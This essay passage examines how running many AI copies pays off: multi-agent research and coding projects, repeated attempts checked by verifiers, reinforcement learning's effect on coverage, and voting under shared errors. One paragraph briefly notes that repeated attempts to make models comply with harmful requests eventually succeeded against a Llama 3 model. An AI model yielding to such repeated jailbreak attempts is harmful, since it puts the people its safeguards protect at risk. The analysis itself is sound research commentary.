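The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work would never matter if it were larger than the number of copies anyone can run. Trammell calls this an empirical question that people have barely studied, and proposes finding that size by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. Existing experiments use much smaller groups, and most of their tasks are closer to office work than to research.

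### A team that searches the web

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the system behind a Claude chatbot feature that researches questions on the web. A lead agent makes a plan, usually starts three to five workers at once, and gives each a part of the question. Each worker searches in its own context and sends back a condensed result. The lead agent then writes the answer or starts more workers.

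On an internal test, this team did 90.2% better than one agent working alone. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. The lead agent and the single agent were both Claude Opus 4, but the workers were Claude Sonnet 4, so the test wasn't a pure comparison of one copy with several.

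The team also used more tokens. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Splitting the job still matters because the lead agent's context holds only 200,000 tokens, and each worker adds another context to search in.

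Early versions divided the work badly. Some started 50 workers for a simple question. In one case, the lead agent told its workers little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The engineers fixed this by having the lead agent give each worker an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules about team size to the lead agent's instructions, from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten workers for complex research.

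The lead agent waits for all its workers before it continues, so one slow search can hold up everything. If each worker has a 10% chance of getting stuck, a team of three gets held up 27% of the time and a team of ten 65%. Even so, working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Anthropic's engineers warned at the time that most programming has fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does.

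### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with teams of up to four copies of one model. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks. To separate the effect of splitting a job from the effect of allowing more steps, they gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps in total, so agents in larger teams got fewer steps each. They tried four kinds of team: one with a lead agent, one in which all the agents exchanged messages, one that combined the two, and one in which the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers.

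| Task | Success of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so in financial analysis the best teams went from 35% to 63%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

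Financial analysis divides naturally because one agent can study a company's filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at how a merger would affect its operations. The Minecraft task, by contrast, is to make an object from raw materials in the right order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved six blocks into place. A team with a lead agent assigned one copy to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. Only the third copy did anything necessary, and by then the team had used part of its allowance on messages.

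Kim and colleagues also measured the teams' coordination overhead relative to a single agent. It was 58% for agents working separately, 285% for a team with a lead agent and 515% for the combined kind. The paper describes these percentages as messages in one place and as tokens in another, so they are only a rough guide to cost.

The researchers used a statistical model of all 260 combinations of model, task and type of team to conclude that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This is plausible because a better agent leaves less room for improvement, but the table doesn't fit the threshold very well. Single agents scored well above it on office tasks, yet one kind of team still did slightly better. They scored below it on command-line tasks, where teams with a lead agent did 19% worse. Whether a task can be divided seems to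 matter more. The statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

The two programming tests used only 20 problems each, so the small losses on repairing software may be due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may coordinate better, but they can also do more on their own, so by this study's reasoning a team would add less on the same tasks.

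### Choosing different parts without being told

A lead agent with a good plan can stop copies from duplicating work. Without one, each copy has to pick a part of the job that the others won't pick. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model are bad at this. The experiment asked 301 people and 16 language models to name any item from each of 12 topics, such as cities, colours and letters. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were told they would earn a reward for matching another participant of the same kind, and some were told they would earn one for differing. The models answered each question 50 times in each condition, with no communication between copies.

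| Instruction | Two people agree | Two copies of one model agree | Two different models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models clearly interpreted the game's rules correctly. When asked for a positive number, they chose 1 in 79% of answers if they had to match, compared with 6% if they could name any number. When they had to differ, their written reasoning included plans to avoid obvious choices and pick obscure ones, but copies that follow the same reasoning tend to pick the same obscure city.

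When two copies of a model were supposed to give different answers, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer only 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Models that reason in writing before they answer were better at giving different answers, as were models that first listed many valid answers and then chose one at random. Raising the temperature also helped, but made it harder for copies to match when they were supposed to. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself made little difference on average. The data are from November 2025, and naming a flower is very different from choosing a bug to fix, so the percentages probably don't carry over to real projects.

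Trammell's point that identical weights help copies coordinate therefore holds when the copies need to agree on something, such as a file format or the name of a function. But identical weights make it harder for copies to choose different tasks from a list. Even if 100 copies each chose one of 100 bugs perfectly at random, they would cover only about 63 on average, because some would choose the same bug. Assigning each copy a different bug from a numbered list covers all 100.

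### A compiler written by sixteen copies

Two large software projects in 2026 show how engineers have handled this. Both accounts come from Anthropic employees who used the company's models. Neither project included a comparison with a single copy, so the speed-up in Amdahl's sense can't be calculated.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. With no lead agent, each copy chose its own next task and claimed it by writing a text file into a shared folder. If two copies tried to claim the same task, the system that merged their files accepted only the first claim, and the second copy had to choose again. When a copy finished its task, it merged its changes with the other copies' work, and a fresh copy took its place.

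This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each copy could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy worked on getting a different open-source program to compile. The division broke down when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single task, so every copy hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, and the sixteen copies made no more progress than one would have.

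Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. Each copy now found different bugs in its own set of files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these took a further search for pairs.

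This turned one indivisible task into many separate ones, but a person had to see how to do it, and a working compiler had to exist already. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the environment the copies worked in. He also gave some copies special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, because the copies often reimplemented existing functions.

The project cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The copies wrote 140 million tokens, which is only about 7 tokens a second each if all 16 ran the whole time. They read far more than they wrote, and tests also took time. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, but for one of them it needs GCC's help with an early stage of booting. The programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke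 working features, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code, and Willison quotes him as saying it resembles "a competent textbook implementation".

### Translating Bun

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude, mostly an early version of Claude Fable 5, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

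Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other copies. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes the copies were interfering with each other's work. They shared a working folder, and one ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in the folder, including those made by other copies. Another ran a command that discards unsaved changes. A separate folder for every copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and any slow ones, and divided the copies among four folders with 16 in each.

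At the peak, 64 copies were running in 16 groups of four. In each group, one copy made a change, two looked for mistakes in it and one applied the corrections. When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a script sorted them by section of the program and divided them among the groups. The compiler ran once at the start of each round so that the copies wouldn't interfere with each other by running it themselves.

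The work on Bun was unusually easy to divide. The old program already defined what every file had to do and how the files fitted together, so the copies didn't have to agree on a design. It also had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig. A team starting a new program would have to create the design and tests first, and do much of that work in sequence.

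Even with these advantages, steps that had to be done in order took most of the time. The copies added more than 750,000 lines on 4 May, the first full day of writing, but none of the code worked yet. It had to compile, then start, then run the tests, and these stages took most of the next ten days. The hardware also slowed the work. The copies shared one machine, which crashed several times during the tests, and a single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes.

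The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. He also says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026) found evidence for this in his installed copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number newer than any official release.

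## Many attempts at one problem when answers can be checked

Both of these projects relied on tests to show which code worked. A good test also makes repeated attempts at one problem worthwhile, since a single success is enough. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. If 99 of 100 attempts at a theorem are nonsense, they waste tokens but do no other harm. The attempts don't depend on each other, so the limits on splitting a job hardly apply.

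### How coverage grows

Suppose one attempt solves a problem with probability p. Each copy makes its own random draws, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each copy has a 5% chance of fixing a bug, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of a fix, and 50 give a 92% chance.

For a set of problems, coverage is the average of this figure over all of them. The average p is not enough to calculate it. If every bug in a set has p = 5%, 50 attempts per bug fix 92% of them. If half the bugs have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0, the average p is still 5%, but 50 attempts per bug fix only 50%. These are nearly all the bugs the model can fix, and more attempts wouldn't fix the half with p = 0.

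Real problem sets look more like the mixed set. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96%. Ten attempts solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

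### The measured curves

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage grows over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Their tasks included CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. They stopped at 250 attempts on the bug reports to save money.

| Model and task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
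|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts, a much weaker model beat the best system at the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt. Weak models could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The Pythia figure for MATH is somewhat suspect, because the experiment checked only the final answer on MATH, and a tiny model that guesses 10,000 times will sometimes get the right number by chance.

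The curves have a regular shape that at first seems to contradict the coverage formula. For a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks by the same factor with every extra attempt, which is exponential decay. Averaged over many problems, it usually shrinks far more slowly, as a power of k:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is close to 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. With b = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

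Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slow decline by differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose the problems' success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts leave 9% of the problems unsolved and 100 leave 1%. If every problem had p = 50%, ten attempts would leave only 0.1%. The easy problems are soon solved, so nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with tiny values of p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average chance of failure follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the number of problems with success rates near p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches 0.

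They also found an exception that fits the theory. Other researchers had repeatedly tried to make several models comply with harmful requests, and the success rate against one version of Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise.

These curves are hard to extend because their far end depends on rare successes, which are the hardest to measure. Suppose 100 attempts at a problem all fail. If the chance of success per attempt is 0, another 10,000 attempts will fail too. If it is 0.1%, 100 failures in a row are still 90% likely, yet at least one of another 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that with n attempts per problem, even an unlimited number of problems doesn't determine coverage beyond n attempts,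 so a forecast has to assume something about the hardest problems.

Repeated attempts also help newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they help more if the copies start from different plans. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026), a planning model suggested approaches to a mathematics problem, and copies of a small Qwen3 reasoning model, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, carried them out. The researchers trained the planner to raise the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed. Compared with plain repetition, planning raised coverage at 64 attempts by an average of 6.4 percentage points and a maximum of 13.4, and 32 planned attempts did better than 64 plain ones. A larger model that solves most of these problems at the first attempt has less to gain.

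### When wrong answers pass

Few verifiers are as strict as Lean. A software test tries a program on a limited number of inputs, and a wrong program can get all of them right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

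Suppose correct answers always pass and a wrong one passes with probability f. An attempt then passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p). If the operator submits the first answer that passes, the probability of submitting a correct one after up to k attempts is

(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

This is a simple case of Iyengar's formula for verifiers that also reject some correct answers. As k grows, the result approaches a ceiling of p/s. With a false-pass rate f of 1%, that ceiling is 92% for a problem with p = 10%, 50% for one with p = 1%, where correct answers are about as common as false passes, and 9% for one with p = 0.1%.

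The earlier mixed set of bugs has 50 that a copy fixes 10% of the time and 50 that it can never fix. We now assume that 1% of wrong repairs pass the tests.

| Attempts allowed per bug | Correct repairs submitted | Wrong repairs submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 31 | 8 |
| 20 | 41 | 13 |
| 50 | 46 | 24 |
| 500 | 46 | 54 |

After 50 attempts, the model finds almost no more correct repairs but still produces wrong ones, mostly for bugs it can't fix. The share of submitted repairs that are correct falls from 84% with one attempt to 46% with 500. If a wrong repair does as much damage as a correct one does good, the manager should stop after about 20 attempts, even if computing is free.

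Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. They had models attempt the short programming problems in HumanEval until an answer passed the original tests, then checked that answer with the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+. When they counted the harm of a wrong answer as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. With heavier penalties, it was zero for some models. The wrong answers that passed the original tests came largely from problems with poor tests, so improving those tests would probably help more than making extra attempts at every problem.

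The ceiling also limits how far copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. If a strong model's first answer is correct more often than a weak model's answers that pass the check are, the weak model can't match it with any number of attempts. Several models in the study fell short of GPT-4o for this reason.

Upgrading the model doesn't remove the need for better tests. Iyengar found that on HumanEval problems, 1.5% of wrong answers from the old model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of wrong answers from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. A strong model's passing answers can still be more reliable, because it makes fewer mistakes. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then at those rates about 12% of the weak model's passing answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

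Accepted answers are more often wrong when they took many attempts to find. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people recheck mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. On problems where two attempts were enough to get a pass, 28% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 35% where it took three or four attempts and 49% where it took five to eight. A mathematics answer can also match the expected result through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that such cases persisted as the number of attempts rose and were more common on harder problems.

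Having a model write more tests may not solve this. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming problems whose descriptions contained a false assumption. For each problem, a selector used model-written tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. When a correct program was available, going from 5 tests to 30 made almost no difference to how often the selector picked a wrong one on HumanEval+, and only a small difference on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems. The extra tests often missed the cases in which the assumption failed.

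Verifiers also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of these solutions failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. More attempts can make up for false rejections if the tests accept some form of the correct answer, but this isn't possible with a single attempt. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of bugs with one attempt, and discarding the repairs that an automatic grader rejected cut this to 25.1%.

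Reliable verifiers are rare outside programming, formal proofs and questions with a known numerical answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that coverage therefore overstates what most users can get from repeated attempts. Without a verifier, they must choose an answer some other way, such as by voting.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions?

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a verifier checks them, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. This usually raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes some solutions so rare that the model no longer finds them even with many attempts.

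A model might solve problem A 40% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training, then solve A 90% of the time and B never after training. Its average success rate with one attempt would rise from 21% to 45%, but its coverage at 128 attempts (the expected share of problems solved at least once) would fall from 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt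 success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained model's less random output explains only part of the gap in coverage, since raising its temperature to restore the randomness didn't bring its coverage back to the base model's level. Distillation, which trains a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, did raise coverage at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could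 already produce.

A plausible cause is that training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and proposes a sequence of problems graded by difficulty as a remedy.

Several later experiments did find new abilities. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved mazes above a certain complexity, even in 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for knowledge tasks that did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. That is a large gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the reversal that Yue and colleagues saw with more attempts.

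*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps reconcile the two sides by tracking individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable as training went on, so the gains did not appear in average coverage.

The balance between single-attempt success and coverage depends on the task and the training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training most often raised single-attempt success and lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. For one Qwen3 model, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code moved coverage on CodeContests in opposite directions.

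The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised coverage at 32 attempts when applied directly to a base model, but lowered it when the model had first been trained to imitate worked solutions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had mostly skipped the imitation stage as well. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes training only on the less successful attempts, by making them less likely, which largely preserved the base model's variety of answers.

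Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could never succeed, however many attempts it had. No finite experiment can establish that, and Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random typing would eventually produce a solution. An operator needs to know which model solves more problems in the number of attempts the budget allows. On current evidence, RL commonly narrows the range of problems a model can solve in mathematics, and real gains in coverage are less frequent. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) likewise attributes most of the improvement in the models it studied to finishing within the token limit and solving familiar kinds of problem more reliably. Most of these experiments used small, openly released models, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

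A company that runs one copy per question should therefore usually prefer the trained model. If it has a reliable verifier and enough computing power for 1,000 attempts at each question, an earlier version might do better, and the company should test both.

### More attempts or longer reasoning?

An operator can also use the extra tokens to let one copy think for longer. Ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 100,000. At 50 tokens a second, the ten copies finish in a little over three minutes, while the single copy takes 33 minutes. The long attempt also costs more per token because of its larger cache.

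Some problems need one long attempt rather than many short ones. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices between two options, and each choice depends on the result of the one before. In a short attempt, the model has room to work out only ten choices and must guess the rest, so it succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries and needs about 710 tries for an even chance of success. In an attempt twice as long, it can work out all 20. Each further choice adds one step to the long attempt but doubles the number of short ones needed. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove that one long chain of reasoning can have an exponential advantage over many short ones on certain problems about whether points in a network are connected, and their experiments with language models support the result.

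*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many real problems are inherently sequential in this way. To simulate several bodies moving under gravity, for example, a computer needs their positions at one moment before it can calculate the next. The paper also includes answering mathematical questions among these problems. But its argument concerns the hardest cases of each kind of problem. Many ordinary cases may have a shortcut, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

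Experiments comparing parallel and sequential attempts with equal compute have had conflicting results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 models carried out long series of simple steps. Taking a majority vote among several short answers at each step helped a little, but one chain of reasoning with the same number of tokens helped much more. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For all three, a vote among separate attempts beat a series of attempts in which the model could see its earlier answers.

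The two results are compatible because the short answers in the Gemma experiment contained no reasoning, whereas each attempt at the competition problems was already a full chain of reasoning. Once an attempt is long enough to complete the steps that depend on each other, starting a new one may help more than continuing, because a copy that continues still has its earlier mistakes in its context and may explore fewer alternatives. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites evidence that the best split between longer attempts and more attempts varies with a problem's difficulty, and that continued reasoning can stop helping or even make answers worse. An operator with a verifier can find a reasonable split by trying several attempt lengths on a sample of problems and comparing how many each length solves with the same total computation.

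## Voting among copies and the errors they share

Without a verifier, a manager can count the copies' answers and adopt the most common one, or take the average if the answers are numbers.

### Why counting can work

Averaging helps when some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose 100 people estimate the length of a wall. Each is typically off by 20 cm and is as likely to guess too long as too short. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 2 cm, because its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of estimates.

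For votes on yes/no questions, the corresponding result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If N voters (an odd number) are each right with probability p, independently of each other, then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N, and the sum runs over every k larger than N/2. At p = 70%, three voters are right together 78% of the time, 11 voters 92% and 101 voters more than 99.9%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an account of an entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems, names this theorem as the basis for voting among a model's attempts. The theorem needs p to be above one half as well as independent errors. At p = 40%, a vote of 11 is right only 25% of the time, and a larger vote does worse.

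### Why copies of one model fall short

On any given question, the copies meet Condorcet's independence condition because each makes its own random draws, so one copy's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But all the copies have the same probability p of answering that question correctly, and p varies between questions. Where training left the model with a false belief, p is low for every copy.

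On a set of yes/no questions, a model might be reliable on most, slightly better than guessing on some, and usually wrong on the rest.

| Share of questions | One copy is right | A vote of 11 is right | A vote of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | almost 0% |
| All questions | 70% | 75% | just under 80% |

Adding copies can't raise this vote's accuracy above 80%, because a larger vote only makes the wrong answer more certain on the last fifth of the questions. Eleven independent voters, each with a 70% chance of being right on every question, would score 92%. Their average accuracy is the same as the copies', but their mistakes aren't concentrated on the same questions. The shared error is the part of the error that every copy makes on a question and that averaging can't remove.

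Accuracy can also rise and then fall as more copies vote. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. One copy scores 65% and a vote of five scores 69%, because accuracy on the easier half rises quickly. Accuracy on the harder half falls more slowly, so the overall score drops to 68% with 11 copies and 58% with 101, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. A manager who tested only small votes would conclude that voting helps and might then use so many copies that accuracy suffers.

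When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half of the votes, as long as every wrong answer gets fewer. If 40% of the copies give the correct answer and the rest divide evenly among three wrong ones, a large vote will almost always be correct. If 45% instead agree on one wrong answer, the correct answer loses. A large vote therefore returns the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

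Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared a vote of 64 samples with a single sample from small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. According to a summary by Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another. The harm is smaller than these percentages suggest, because they include every question on which the chance dropped, even if only from 10% to 0. The total score falls only if the losses outweigh the gains on other questions.

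### Where voting helps

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting among samples from one language model and called it self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning several times at a temperature above 0, and the vote counts only the final answers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on the school maths questions of GSM8K, and by 11.0 and 12.2 points on two other sets of word problems.

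Voting works well for arithmetic because copies that calculate correctly get the same number, while those that make mistakes tend to get different ones. One copy may forget to carry a digit, another may misread a price and a third may stop a step too early. If 40% of the copies give the correct answer, 36, and the others spread evenly over 20 wrong numbers, each wrong number gets about 3% of the votes, and a vote among 25 copies will almost always pick 36. But if the question contains a trap that leads most copies to the same wrong answer, the vote will pick that answer instead.

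### The effective number of copies

Each copy's error on a question is the sum of the model's mean error on that question, which all copies share, and a random remainder that differs from copy to copy. The shared error can be summarised by A, the variance of the mean error across questions, and the remainder by B, its average variance. Averaging the answers of N copies divides B by N and leaves A unchanged, so the variance of the group's error is A + B/N.

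The error correlation is the shared portion of the variance, ρ = A/(A + B). The effective number of copies is the number of independent answerers whose average would be as accurate:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N copies whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N independent votes when ρ = 0 and to one vote when ρ = 1. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the effective number of independent votes, N_eff, approaches 1/ρ as N grows. *Model Capability Dominates* calculates that at ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Increasing the number of attempts to a million would raise this only to 3.3.

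The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide for votes. In the table above, ρ is 0.36, so 11 copies are equivalent to 2.4 independent voters. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would score 78%, which is reasonably close to the copies' 75%. But suppose the model is always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the others. Then ρ is 0.25 and the formula gives at most four effective voters, yet a large enough vote gets every question right. The formula fails here because a vote depends on whether the correct answer is the most common one, which ρ doesn't measure.

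### Two and a half million estimates

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the shared error on Fermi problems. Solving a Fermi problem means using rough factors to estimate a quantity that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a particular conference. The researchers collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The main test had 529 questions, and each model answered each question about 350 times, in teams of 2 to 30 copies that didn't communicate at first.

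They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. The team's answer was the geometric mean of the copies' estimates, which averages their errors on this scale. Averaging ought to suit Fermi problems because high and low guesses can cancel out, whereas in a vote a wrong guess can only be outnumbered.

On any given question, copies on the same team erred independently. The correlation between two teammates' errors, measured from the mean for that question and run, was between −0.01 and +0.03. Across questions, however, the correlation ρ had a median of 0.906, so nearly all of the variation in error came from the question. Thirty copies were therefore worth 1.1 independent estimators, the most that any number of copies could be worth at that ρ.

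A team of 30 copies reduced a single copy's average error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. The researchers then simulated how much averaging could have achieved if the copies had not tended to err in the same direction, by keeping the size of every error but giving it a random sign. In that simulation, teams of 30 reduced the error by 74–79%. The model with the largest actual gain, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was typically wrong by a factor of about 50 with one copy and about 40 with 30. With random signs, the factor would have been about 2.6. A team of 30 copies of Llama 3.3 70B did no better than one copy.

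All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the median crossover point was about 2 million. This pattern explained only 17% of their shared error. A correction fitted to questions with known answers removed each model's overall bias but couldn't remove errors specific to each question, so it raised the median gain for a team of 30 only from 1.5% to 4.3%.

More randomness didn't help much either. For four of the models, the researchers raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, which roughly quadrupled the spread of the estimates but changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. The extra spread is mostly noise that a larger group averages away. When copies in teams of five could read each other's estimates and revise their own, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error didn't fall. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error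 than those models' own teams, but it didn't beat the team of copies of its best member.

The results were similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with a single set of prompts and with questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. On a third set, where the models guessed the number of objects in a container, gpt-oss-20b was an exception, with a ρ of only 0.19, and a team of 30 reduced its error by 21.7%. The exact figure means little because this set has only 15 questions, but the formula does predict a larger gain when estimates scatter.

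### What the correlation leaves out

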